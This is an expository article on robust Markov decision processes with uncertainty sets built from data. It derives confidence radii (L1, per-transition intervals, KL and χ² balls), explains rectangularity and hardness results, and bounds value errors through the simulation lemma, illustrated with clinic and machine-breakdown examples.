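# Robust Markov decision processes built from data: how the uncertainty set shrinks with more samples and how close the robust policy comes to the optimum

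## What is a robust Markov decision process, and why build its uncertainty set from data?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a planner who acts step by step in a system that responds partly at random. Operations researchers developed it in the late 1940s and 1950s for problems such as managing inventory, and it now underlies reinforcement learning. A robust MDP is a variant for a planner who does not know the response probabilities exactly. The planner specifies a set of possible values for these probabilities, then looks for the way of acting whose worst result over that set is best.

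### Planning with a known model

An MDP has S states and A actions. In state s the planner picks an action a and collects a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1. The system then moves to a random next state, drawn from a probability vector p(s,a) with one entry per state. The process is called "Markov" because this vector depends only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule for picking actions. Its value V(s) is the expected total of future rewards starting from state s, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), no value can exceed 1/(1−γ). This number is also the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count.

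The value of the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, p(s,a)\cdot V \,\right]$$

Here p(s,a)·V is the average of V over the next state. The planner can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly replacing it with the value of the right-hand side. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the standard proof that this converges to a unique solution. The proof also shows that choosing the maximising action in each state is then optimal from every starting state, so the best policy needs no memory or randomisation.

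### What goes wrong when the model is an estimate

All of this assumes that the planner knows p(s,a), but usually the planner has only counts. If action a was taken n times in state s and led to state s′ k times, the natural estimate of the probability of that transition is k/n. These estimates form the nominal model, and the nominal policy is the one that would be optimal if they were exact. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) wrote that the usual practice was to compute the nominal policy and ignore the statistical errors, and warned that this can seriously degrade performance.

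For example, suppose a clinic has 1,000 records of a standard treatment, with 600 recoveries, and three records of a new treatment, all recoveries. A patient who recovers yields a reward of 1 in every later period, and a patient who does not yields nothing. With γ = 0.9, these rewards are worth 10 when they begin, one period after treatment, so a treatment with recovery probability q has value 0.9 × 10 × q = 9q. In the nominal model the standard treatment is worth 5.4 and the new one 9, so the nominal policy uses the new one. If the new treatment's real recovery rate is 50%, the policy delivers 4.5, which is half of what the planner expected and less than the standard treatment would have given.

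Two recoveries out of three are enough to make the nominal policy choose the new treatment. If the real recovery rate is 50%, at least two of three patients recover half the time, and each time the policy picks the worse treatment. The new treatment's estimated value is correct on average over all the datasets the clinic might have collected, at 4.5. But the larger of the two treatments' estimates averages about 6.1 (taking the standard treatment's rate as known to be 60%), which is more than any policy can achieve. The maximisation causes this overestimate because it selects actions whose samples happened to turn out well, and an action with few samples is more likely to have an estimate far above its true value.

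Problems with many steps add a second distortion. Transition probabilities compound over the steps, so the value of even a fixed policy is a nonlinear function of them, and unbiased estimates of the probabilities can give a biased estimate of the value. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and variance approximation in value function estimates*, derived closed-form approximations for the bias and variance of the value estimate and illustrated them with a mail-order catalog firm's mailing and transaction records.

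### The robust problem and its Bellman equation

The robust planner surrounds each estimated vector p̂(s,a) with a set 𝒫(s,a) of plausible vectors. Below, this set is usually an L1 ball of radius β, which contains every probability vector within L1 distance β of p̂(s,a). The L1 distance between two probability vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. It is twice the total variation distance, so it never exceeds 2. The uncertainty set, which many papers call the ambiguity set, consists of every model the planner can assemble by taking one vector from each set 𝒫(s,a). A policy's robust value is its lowest expected discounted return over all models in the uncertainty set, and the robust policy has the highest robust value.

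The robust value obeys a modified Bellman equation, with a minimum inside the maximum:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s,a)} p\cdot V \,\right]$$

For an L1 ball of radius β, the inner minimum can be found by hand by moving up to β/2 of probability from the next states with the highest values to the one with the lowest. The clinic has only two outcomes, so the recovery rate falls by at most β/2. Radii of 0.1 for the standard treatment and 1.8 for the new one are large enough for the sets to contain both true rates with at least 95% probability, by an inequality given in the next section. The worst plausible recovery rates are then 55% and 10%, and the robust values are 4.95 and 0.9, so the robust policy keeps the standard treatment.

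Repeated substitution solves this equation too, because its right-hand side is a γ-contraction, meaning that applying it to two guesses multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Iyengar proves this as follows. Let U and V be two guesses that differ by at most d in any state, and let p minimise p·V. Since p is a probability vector, p·U is at most p·V + d, so the minimum for U is at most the minimum for V plus d. The same argument works with U and V swapped, so the two minima differ by at most d. Multiplying by γ reduces that bound to γd, and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase it. The equation therefore has exactly one solution. Starting from V = 0, the error after t rounds is at most γᵗ/(1−γ), so an accuracy of 0.01 takes 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99.

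The idea dates back to Satia and Lave in 1973, but Iyengar pointed out that they and others after them took the set of models as given and did not discuss how to construct it. The modern form dates from 2005, when it was developed independently by Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Iyengar (2005), in the journal version of the earlier report. Both built their sets from confidence regions, the statistical ranges that contain an unknown quantity with a chosen probability. According to Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui found the efficient algorithms first, while Iyengar proved that the recursion computes the robust value. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) had already shown that their algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman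 recursion. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010) then derived the set from an observed history of the system and extended the theory to a wider class of sets in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a working paper published in 2013.

### Why the set has to be rectangular

The robust Bellman equation uses the worst transition probability vector for each state-action pair separately. This is valid when the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of those choices. A set made of separate L1 balls around each p̂(s,a) is rectangular, but a set with a constraint that links different pairs is not.

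Suppose a process has two stages, and the chance of earning a reward of 1 is q in one stage and 1−q in the other, where q is unknown. Without discounting, the expected total reward is 1 for every value of q. Minimizing over q separately in each stage gives a total of 0, because it sets q to 0 in one stage and 1 in the other, but no model in the uncertainty set combines those two values.

Grand-Clément stresses that the robust recursion contracts for any uncertainty set, so it always converges to a solution. Without rectangularity, that solution may not be the correct robust value. Grand-Clément proves that the recursion gives the correct value for every choice of rewards (including rewards that depend on the next state), starting point and discount factor if and only if the set's convex hull is rectangular. The convex hull is the set together with all mixtures of its members.

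Nor is there a general shortcut. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem with the proof that solving robust MDPs with general uncertainty sets is NP-hard, even if the sets are convex, which means that no one knows a method whose running time stays polynomial in the size of the problem. Even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be this hard. Grand-Clément retells an elegant proof by Joel Goh and coauthors:

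- Take a network of S points with one-way links, and ask whether some closed tour along the links visits every point exactly once. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard hard problem.
- Make each point a state, with a single action, and pay a reward of 1 at the starting point and 0 elsewhere. Let the uncertainty set hold all transition matrices that use only existing links and whose columns, as well as rows, sum to one.
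- The column condition forces the average time between visits to the starting point to be at most S steps. From this it follows that the return is at least 1/(1−γˢ).
- The worst case reaches that floor only if the system comes back after exactly S steps every time, and that is possible only if a full tour exists.

Anyone who could compute the worst case could therefore solve the tour problem. The set in this proof is a convex polytope, which is a simple shape. The difficulty comes from the column condition, which links the rows.

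Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed that, when the set is convex, the problem remains tractable even if the worst case links the actions within a state, as long as it stays separate across states. Under this weaker condition, the best policy may have to randomise. Below, "rectangular" means separate for each state-action pair unless stated otherwise. Rectangularity makes the problem easier to solve, but a rectangular set can include combinations of errors that a planner with more knowledge would rule out.

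The recursion takes a new minimum at every step, as if an opponent could pick a new vector each time the system returned to the same state, whereas the true model never changes. Iyengar proved that a stationary policy, one that always treats a given state in the same way, has the same worst case whether the opponent must commit to one model or may keep switching. Grand-Clément's results show that, for closed rectangular sets, even a policy that learns as it goes cannot guarantee more against a fixed model, contrary to what Iyengar suggested. Such a set contains a model in which the robust policy is optimal and earns exactly its robust value. No policy does better in that model, so none can have a higher worst case.

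### An accurate value, a safe value and a good policy

Guarantees in this field concern three quantities. The estimation error is the difference between a policy's values under the nominal and true models. The guaranteed lower bound is the policy's robust value. The suboptimality gap is the optimal policy's value minus the chosen policy's value, both under the true model.

The lower bound requires only containment, meaning that the true model lies in the uncertainty set. A policy's robust value is its minimum value over the models in that set, so under containment its true value cannot be below its robust value. If the data give containment with probability at least 1−δ, the lower bound holds with at least that probability. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem offer this guarantee.

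The gap is harder to determine because it also depends on policies the planner did not choose. Belomestny (2021) points out that even knowing a policy's value precisely does not reliably indicate how far the policy is from optimal. The table shows how far apart the numbers can be in the clinic example. Every row has the same data, and only the new treatment's real recovery rate changes.

| Real rate, new treatment | Policy | Value in nominal model | True value | Lower bound | Suboptimality gap |
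|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nominal (new treatment) | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | robust (standard treatment) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.95 | 0 |
| 70% | nominal (new treatment) | 9.0 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 70% | robust (standard treatment) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.95 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the planner knows the chosen policy's value exactly and the lower bound holds comfortably, but that value is 0.9 below what the better treatment would achieve, because the better treatment had only three records. Robustness protects the planner from choosing overrated actions but doesn't help identify underrated ones.

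Some papers use "gap" to mean the shortfall in robust value, measured over an uncertainty set centred on the true model. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) bounds this shortfall. In the last row it would be zero, because the standard treatment still has the better worst case when the same radii are placed around the true rates. A small shortfall in robust value therefore does not imply a small suboptimality gap.

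### Why the data should set the radius

The lower bound requires a set large enough to contain the true transition probabilities, but a set that is too large makes the robust policy useless. At the maximum radius of 2, every ball contains every probability vector. The inner minimum is then the value of the worst state for every action, so the robust policy chooses the action with the largest immediate reward, regardless of where it leads. Data provide a principled way to choose a size between these extremes. With more samples, a smaller ball achieves the same confidence, so an action with 1,000 records gets a much smaller ball than one with three. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that sets built as confidence regions are overly conservative, but their alternative also uses data to determine the set's size and position.

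This reasoning applies to uncertainty that more data would remove. A planner may also worry that the system will be different when the policy is used. Yang and colleagues give the example of a treatment plan for hospital A when the only available dataset comes from hospital B. More records from B will improve the estimates of B's probabilities but won't reduce the difference between the hospitals. A set meant to cover that difference needs a radius based on how far A might depart from B, and that radius should not shrink to zero as records are added. Both worries lead to the same equation, so they are easy to confuse. Unless stated otherwise, the true model below is both the one that generated the data and the one that describes the system where the policy will be used.

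The numbers from here on come from one example with S = 10 states and A = 2 actions, hence 20 state-action pairs. The rewards are known. Each pair has its own vector of ten next-state probabilities, nine of them free because they sum to one, which makes 180 unknown numbers. The data consist of n independent observations of the next state for each pair, or N = 20n in total. The failure probability is δ = 0.05, so with probability at least 95%, all 20 true vectors lie inside their balls. The discount factor is either 0.9, for an effective horizon of 10 steps and values between 0 and 10, or 0.99, for 100 steps and values between 0 and 100. A suboptimality gap of 1 is a tenth of the largest possible value in the first case and a hundredth in the second.

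## How large must the set be to contain the true model?

The guaranteed lower bound depends on containment, so the radius must be large enough to make containment likely. For an L1 ball, the usual choice is

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

where log is the natural logarithm. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, proved that with this radius the set contains the true model with probability at least 1−δ. The core of the proof is an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. The derivation below follows a simpler proof of it by Petrik and Russell.

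### Deriving the L1 radius

For one state-action pair, let p be the true vector of next-state probabilities and p̂ its estimate from n independent observations of the next state. For any subset Q of next states, let p(Q) and p̂(Q) be the total probabilities of Q under p and p̂.

The L1 distance between p̂ and p is twice the largest error over all such subsets. Both vectors sum to one, so the total amount by which p̂ overestimates the probabilities of some next states equals the total amount by which it underestimates others. The L1 distance is the sum of these two totals. No subset has a larger error than the set of overestimated states, whose error is the total overestimate. For example, if p̂ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the largest subset error is 0.1 and the L1 distance is 0.2.

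For a subset fixed in advance, p̂(Q) is simply the share of the n observations that landed in Q. This is an average of n independent variables, each equal to 0 or 1, with mean p(Q). Hoeffding's inequality of 1963, which Devroye (1991), in *Exponential Inequalities in Nonparametric Estimation*, restates, limits how far such an average is likely to stray from its mean. In its one-sided form it gives

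$$\Pr\left[\hat p(Q) - p(Q) \ge \tfrac{\beta}{2}\right] \le e^{-2n(\beta/2)^2} = e^{-n\beta^2/2}$$

The subset with the largest error depends on the data, however, so the planner needs a guarantee for every subset at once. The union bound provides one: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. There are 2^S subsets, and two of them (the empty set and the full set) can never have an error. Adding up the other 2^S − 2 gives the Weissman inequality:

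$$\Pr\left[\lVert \hat p - p\rVert_1 \ge \beta\right] \le (2^S-2)\,e^{-n\beta^2/2}$$

This bound covers one state-action pair, but the set must contain the true transition probabilities for all SA pairs. A second union bound, over the pairs, allows each one a failure probability of δ/(SA). Setting the right-hand side equal to δ/(SA), rounding 2^S − 2 up to 2^S and solving for β gives the radius above.

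The clinic example has two outcomes and two treatments, so the exact count is two subsets and two pairs. At δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.094 for the treatment with 1,000 records and 1.71 for the treatment with three. These are slightly below the 0.1 and 1.8 used earlier.

The derivation does not involve a policy, so the lower bound holds for every policy simultaneously, including one the planner picked after studying the same data. Choosing the policy this way therefore does not lower the confidence level.

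### What the radius depends on

In the running example, with ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the formula reduces to β = 5.08/√n.

| Samples per pair (n) | Samples in all (N) | Radius β | Probability the worst case can move (β/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

With six samples or fewer the formula exceeds the maximum radius of 2, so the data have no effect on the worst case.

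The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of independent observations, because sampling errors partly cancel. The sum of the errors typically grows like √n, so their average is of order 1/√n. Making the radius ten times smaller therefore requires a hundred times as many observations.

The other inputs enter through the logarithm, which is 12.9 in the example. Of this, 6.9 comes from the 2^S subsets, 3.0 from the 20 pairs and 3.0 from the failure probability. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% enlarges the radius by only 14%, and doubling the number of actions enlarges it by less than 3%. The number of states has a larger effect because log 2^S is proportional to S, so the radius grows roughly like √S. With 100 states instead of ten, the radius at n = 1,000 is 0.39 rather than 0.16.

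Petrik and Russell describe the radius as growing linearly with the number of states S, but it grows with the square root of S. They also say that the dataset must grow about quadratically with S, which is correct for the total number of samples N. Keeping the radius constant takes a number of samples per state-action pair proportional to S, and the number of pairs also grows with S.

The L1 error itself can grow like √S, so this factor is not an artefact of adding up so many subsets. If all S next states are equally likely, a normal approximation gives an average error of √(2(S−1)/(πn)). In the running example at n = 1,000, this average is 0.076, about half the radius. A radius about twice the average error seems reasonable for covering 20 pairs at once with 95% confidence.

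The radius is more oversized when one next state is much more likely than the others. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate the original Weissman theorem, whose exponent depends on how evenly the true probabilities can be split between two groups of states. The simple version above assumes an even split. If one next state has probability 0.9, the sharper exponent makes the radius 15% smaller, and at 0.99, 35% smaller. But the planner doesn't know the true probabilities and would have to justify assuming an uneven split some other way.

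### Intervals for each probability

Instead of bounding the whole vector, the planner can put an interval around each transition probability. This is the usual practice in statistical model checking, a field that verifies properties of systems from simulated runs. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, describe the standard recipe, which divides δ equally among all transitions and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each. With a share δ′ for one transition, the interval is

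$$\hat p(s') \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta')}{2n}}$$

The running example has 200 transitions, so δ′ = 0.00025, and at n = 1,000 the interval is ±0.067. Whether this is better than the L1 ball depends on the values of the next states. Suppose the ten estimated probabilities are all 0.1. If one next state is disastrous and the other nine are equally good, the intervals let the worst case move 0.067 of probability to the disastrous state, against 0.080 for the L1 ball. But if five states are bad and five are good, the intervals let it move 0.067 to each bad state, or 0.335 in total, while the L1 ball still allows only 0.080. The total is larger because separate intervals allow five large errors in the same direction at once, which is unlikely.

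With only two possible next states, the two constructions coincide when they use the same failure probability. The planner then needs only one interval per pair, since the two next-state probabilities sum to one.

Hoeffding's inequality also treats every probability as if it were near one half, where sampling noise is greatest. A transition with probability p has variance p(1−p) per observation, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.09 at p = 0.1. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance v:

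$$|\hat p(s') - p(s')| \le \sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2/\delta')}{n}} + \frac{\log(2/\delta')}{3n}$$

For p = 0.1 and n = 1,000 this gives ±0.043 instead of ±0.067. But v depends on p, which is unknown. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that substituting the safe value v = 0.25 into Bennett's closely related but tighter inequality always gives a wider interval than Hoeffding's, and Bernstein's is wider still. Estimating v from the data helps only when p is far from one half, and even then, in their experience, only for large n.

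Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend methods designed for counts. One of these, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses exact binomial probabilities to find every value of p for which the observed count would not be too extreme. With 100 occurrences in 1,000 samples and the same δ′, it runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.14, about half the width of Hoeffding's interval from 0.033 to 0.167. Several popular alternatives, including the textbook normal approximation and the Wilson interval without a continuity correction, do not reach the stated confidence for every p. At best they reach it on average over p, which does not guarantee that the set contains the true model with that confidence.

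They also point out that the union bound over pairs is slightly loose when the pairs' samples are independent. Each pair can then have a failure probability of 1 − (1−δ)^(1/SA), which is 0.00256 rather than 0.0025 in the running example. This shrinks the L1 radius by about a tenth of a percent, so most planners can ignore it.

### Balls whose radius falls as 1/n

Another family of sets measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

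$$D(\hat p\,\|\,p) = \sum_{s'} \hat p(s')\log\frac{\hat p(s')}{p(s')}$$

This divergence times n is the logarithm of how much likelier the observed counts are under the estimate than under p. A KL ball therefore contains the vectors under which the data are nearly as likely as under the estimate. The KL constraints that Mardia and colleagues, among others, have studied shrink like 1/n, which at first looks much faster than the 1/√n rate of the L1 radius.

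The difference is only one of units. KL divergence is zero when the two vectors agree, and its slope there is also zero, so for small errors it behaves like a squared distance. Squaring an error of order 1/√n gives 1/n. Pinsker's inequality converts back:

$$\lVert \hat p - p\rVert_1 \le \sqrt{2\,D(\hat p\,\|\,p)}$$

Quadrupling n cuts the KL radius to a quarter and halves the largest L1 distance that Pinsker's inequality allows, as before.

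The classical choice of KL radius relies on Wilks' theorem. If all S next states are possible, the distribution of 2n·D(p̂‖p) approaches a χ² distribution with S−1 degrees of freedom as n grows. The planner sets the radius to q/(2n), where q is the value that a variable with this χ² distribution exceeds with probability δ/(SA). In the running example q is 25.5, so the radius is 0.0127 at n = 1,000. By Pinsker's inequality, every vector in the ball is within 0.160 of the estimate in L1 distance, almost exactly the radius from the Weissman inequality. The KL ball lies inside the L1 ball here and is smaller in most directions.

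The χ² ball limits the sum of (p̂(s′) − p(s′))²/p(s′) over next states, and its large-sample radius is q/n, or 0.0255. *Sharp Concentration Inequalities for the Centered Relative Entropy* (2021) notes that a class of divergences, including KL, resembles χ² for small errors, so the planner's choice among them matters little when n is large and no next state is rare.

The large-sample radius does not guarantee 95% containment at any particular n. For example, suppose an action leads to a dangerous state with probability 2% and to a safe one otherwise, and a planner with 100 samples wants 95% confidence for this state-action pair alone. The KL radius is then 3.84/200 = 0.0192. With probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 13%, the dangerous state never appears in the data. The true vector's divergence is then −log 0.98 = 0.0202, so it lies outside the ball. The failure rate is therefore at least 13% instead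 of 5%. Collecting 10,000 samples fixes this for the 2% transition, but a transition with probability 0.02% then fails in the same way.

Finite-sample KL radii exist, though they are larger. The oldest follows from the method of types, which counts the possible frequency vectors and bounds the probability of each. It gives 0.055 in the running example at n = 1,000. *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy* (2019) compares the divergence with a gamma distribution, and the resulting bound is

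$$\Pr\left[D(\hat p\,\|\,p)\ge \varepsilon\right] \le e^{-n\varepsilon}\left(\frac{e\,n\,\varepsilon}{S-1}\right)^{S-1} \quad\text{for } \varepsilon > \frac{S-1}{n}$$

where ε here is the KL radius. This lowers the radius to 0.024, still nearly twice the large-sample figure. There is a limit to how much further such bounds can fall: Mardia and colleagues show that when all next states are equally likely and n is at least 15 times S, the average divergence is at least (S−1)/(2n). Translated into L1 distance, this again gives √(S/n).

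The table compares these sets in the running example at n = 1,000. The second-to-last column shows the largest probability that each set allows for a next state that never appeared in the data.

| Set | Radius in its own units | Largest L1 distance from the estimate | Probability allowed for an unseen next state | Guarantee at finite n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 ball | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.080 | yes |
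| Hoeffding intervals | 0.067 | up to 0.67 | 0.067 | yes |
| KL ball, gamma bound | 0.024 | at most 0.218 | 0.023 | yes |
| KL ball, large-sample | 0.0127 | at most 0.160 | 0.013 | no |
| χ² ball, large-sample | 0.0255 | at most 0.160 | 0.025 | no |

In practice, the L1 and KL balls differ most in how they treat rare events. If 1,000 samples include no visits to some state, the L1 ball still allows an 8% chance of going there, which is not credible. If that state is a disaster, an outcome that the data nearly rule out dominates the L1 worst case. The KL ball with the gamma bound allows at most a 2.3% chance, even though its guaranteed L1 extent is larger.

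The order of the arguments in a KL ball matters, because D(p‖p̂) is infinite whenever p gives positive probability to a state with no observations. A ball in that divergence, however large its radius, therefore excludes the true model whenever a possible transition is absent from the data. A χ² ball that divides by p̂ instead of p has the same problem.

The L1 ball remains the standard choice in theory, although it treats rare events loosely. It has a simple finite-sample radius. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) note in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that the ball's flat-sided shape also makes the worst case faster to compute than for KL.

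### Pairs without data and transitions that cannot happen

Real datasets rarely contain the same number of samples for every pair, so each pair gets a radius based on its own count. In a dataset that averages 1,000 samples per pair, a pair with 200 has a radius of 0.36 instead of 0.16. A pair with no samples has no estimate, so *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) follows a common convention and assigns it a uniform estimate with a radius of 2. The choice of estimate is arbitrary but harmless at that radius. With a small radius, however, the planner would be relying on information that isn't in the data.

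Knowledge of the system can shrink the set without more samples. If only m next states are possible from a state-action pair, the planner can replace 2^S − 2 with 2^m − 2. *Online Scheduling for Throughput Maximization of Time-varying Markovian Channels with Unknown Statistics* (2026) does this for a wireless network. Part of the next state there is a timer that resets whenever a user is scheduled, so only the channel's condition is random. With 100 states, two actions and 1,000 samples per pair, knowing that each pair has three possible successors reduces the radius from 0.39 to 0.14. The planner must also exclude the impossible states from the ball. Otherwise, the worst-case model moves probability to the worst state in the system, even if the action cannot lead there.

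A transition that never appears in the data may still be possible. One with probability 3% has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 samples. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe a way to identify the possible successors if the planner knows a minimum for every nonzero transition probability. Once the lower limits of the observed successors' intervals sum to more than one minus this minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another successor.

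Sometimes most of the system is known. Petrik and colleagues consider an energy trader with a battery. The physics of charging is well understood and only prices are uncertain, so the trader has to estimate ten transition vectors, one for each price level, instead of about 1,000, one for each state-action pair. Every observed price change helps estimate these ten vectors, regardless of how full the battery was. However, a rectangular set built from the shared vectors still allows the worst-case price movements to differ between battery levels, so the robust value remains somewhat pessimistic.

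### Sample counts that depend on the results

The derivation assumed that n was fixed in advance. But counts often depend on earlier outcomes, because people repeat actions that went well and abandon those that went badly. Suppose a clinic stops using a new treatment after the first failure. If the true recovery rate is 50%, the estimated rate averages only 31%, since half of these trials end after one patient with an estimate of zero. The derivation therefore doesn't justify using a fixed-n radius for such data.

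The standard fix is to imagine a stack of cards for each state-action pair. Each card shows a next state drawn from the true transition probabilities, and the system turns over the next card every time the pair occurs. Earlier outcomes may influence when or whether the next card is turned, but they do not change what is written on it. If the estimates based on the first card, the first two cards, and so on are all within their radii, then the final estimate is too, regardless of why sampling stopped there.

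*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* obtains this with a third union bound, over every possible count up to a maximum K. With K = 10,000, the running example's radius at n = 1,000 rises from 0.16 to 0.21. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) needs no maximum because it allows a failure probability proportional to 1/t² at each time t, and these probabilities have a finite sum.

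Adding up all the counts is wasteful, because the estimates after 1,000 and 1,001 samples are nearly the same. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) uses a version of the Weissman inequality that holds at every count simultaneously. In the notation used here, its radius is

$$\beta_n = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)\log\frac{\sqrt{n+1}\,(2^S-2)\,SA}{\delta}}$$

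At n = 1,000 this is 0.18, only 13% more than the fixed-n radius. Some increase is unavoidable because the error of an average eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n. With any fixed-n radius, a planner who could sample indefinitely and stop at the worst moment would end up with a set that excludes the true model.

Similar results exist for KL divergence. *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) bounds the sum of divergences over all pairs along a trajectory. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs sets, valid at every sample size, for whole transition vectors. It also shows that finding the worst case over these sets reduces to a one-dimensional search, which removes some of the L1 ball's computational advantage.

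### Samples from a single trajectory

The dependence between successive states in one long run of a system is less of a problem for estimating transition probabilities than it seems. By the Markov property, each time the system is in state s and the planner takes action a, the next state is a new draw from p(s,a), independent of how the system got there. The card stacks therefore describe a single trajectory correctly. The planner cannot control how often the trajectory visits each state-action pair, and therefore needs the radius that holds at every count. Rarely visited pairs will have large balls.

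Whether the recorded next states really come from p(s,a) matters more. Petrik and Russell state this as their only assumption about the data and impose no condition on the policy that generated them. The assumption fails if doctors give the new treatment mainly to patients who look healthy and the records don't include how they looked, because the recorded recovery rate is then too high for patients in general. The rate is also too high if the dataset omits patients who dropped out because they were getting worse. Duplicated records violate the assumption too. They leave the estimate roughly right but inflate n, which makes the radius too small. More data of the same kind won't correct any of these errors, and will make the planner more confident in a set that excludes the true model.

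### Using the data to choose the set

A planner can compute policies freely from the data, but using the resulting robust values to choose the set can invalidate its confidence level. Suppose someone builds an L1 ball, an interval set and a KL ball, each with 95% confidence, and keeps whichever gives the highest robust value. They no longer have 95% confidence in the chosen set, because a high robust value is more likely to come from a set that happens to exclude the true model.

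If the planner lists J candidate constructions before looking at the data and gives each a failure probability of δ/J, all the candidates contain the true model simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ. Their intersection then contains it too, so the planner can use the intersection, which is no larger than any single candidate and is rectangular if they all are. Dividing δ by J adds log J inside the square root, which enlarges the running example's L1 radius by about 8% for ten candidates.

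Alternatively, the planner can use half the data to choose the construction and the other half to build the set. This multiplies the radius by √2 (a 41% increase), so it is worthwhile only if there are a great many candidates (about 400,000 in the running example) or they can't be listed beforehand. Splitting is safer for a planner who wants to look at the data before merging states, discarding apparently impossible transitions or tuning the radius, because such choices seldom come from a list written in advance.

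## How does the discount factor turn a small model error into a large value error?

The radius limits the error in a single transition, but a policy's value depends on a long run of transitions. A result called the simulation lemma connects the two. Suppose the transition probabilities of two models differ by at most β in L1 distance for every state-action pair. Then the values of any fixed policy under the two models differ by at most

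$$\frac{\gamma\beta}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is 45β at γ = 0.9 and 4,950β at γ = 0.99, so an effective horizon ten times longer multiplies the effect of the same model error by 110.

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the first version of the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They were designing an algorithm to explore an unknown system and used the lemma to decide when it had visited a state often enough for its estimates to be reliable. Their version limits the error in each probability separately. For a value error of ε, it requires an accuracy of order ε²/(S²T⁴), where T is the effective horizon times a logarithmic factor. This was enough to show that the data requirement grows polynomially. The L1 version requires far less accuracy and has a shorter proof.

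### Proof for one policy and two models

Fix a policy, and let P₁ and P₂ be the matrices whose row for state s holds the next-state probabilities under the policy's action there. The policy's values satisfy V₁ = r + γP₁V₁ and V₂ = r + γP₂V₂. The first equation rearranges to (I − γP₁)V₁ = r, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying V₂ by the same matrix and using the second equation gives (I − γP₁)V₂ = r − γ(P₁ − P₂)V₂. Subtracting this from the first result and inverting the matrix gives

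$$V_1 - V_2 = \gamma\,(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}(P_1-P_2)\,V_2$$

The term (P₁ − P₂)V₂ is the error from using the wrong probabilities for one step and valuing everything afterwards with V₂. Switching models shifts at most β/2 of probability between next states. Each unit of shifted probability changes the expected value by at most the difference between the largest and smallest entries of V₂. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the one-step error is at most β/(2(1−γ)).

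The inverse matrix equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, so applying it to the one-step errors gives their expected discounted sum under the first model. Multiplying by P₁ averages errors over states, so it cannot increase the largest one. The sum is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) times the largest one-step error, which proves the lemma. Petrik and colleagues prove the same identity. Their rewards run from −R to R, and rescaling them to [0,1] turns their bound into the one above.

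One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the value at stake in each mistaken transition, since a wrong transition can lead from the best state to the worst and affect every later reward. The other comes from the number of steps at which the mistake recurs. An error in the rewards has only the second effect, because it doesn't change where the system goes. The version of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) shows that if every reward is off by at most 0.01, the value is off by at most 0.01/(1−γ).

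### A rare failure that nearly reaches the bound

Suppose a machine earns 1 per period while it works. In each period it breaks down with probability q, and a broken machine earns nothing forever. The value W of a working machine satisfies W = 1 + γ(1−q)W, so

$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

Raising q from 0 to 0.001 moves 0.001 of probability from "working" to "broken", so the L1 distance between the two models is 0.002. At γ = 0.9, the value falls from 10 to 9.91, a loss of 0.09, and the simulation lemma's upper bound on the loss is also 0.09. At γ = 0.99, the value falls from 100 to 91.0, a loss of 9.0, and the upper bound is 9.9.

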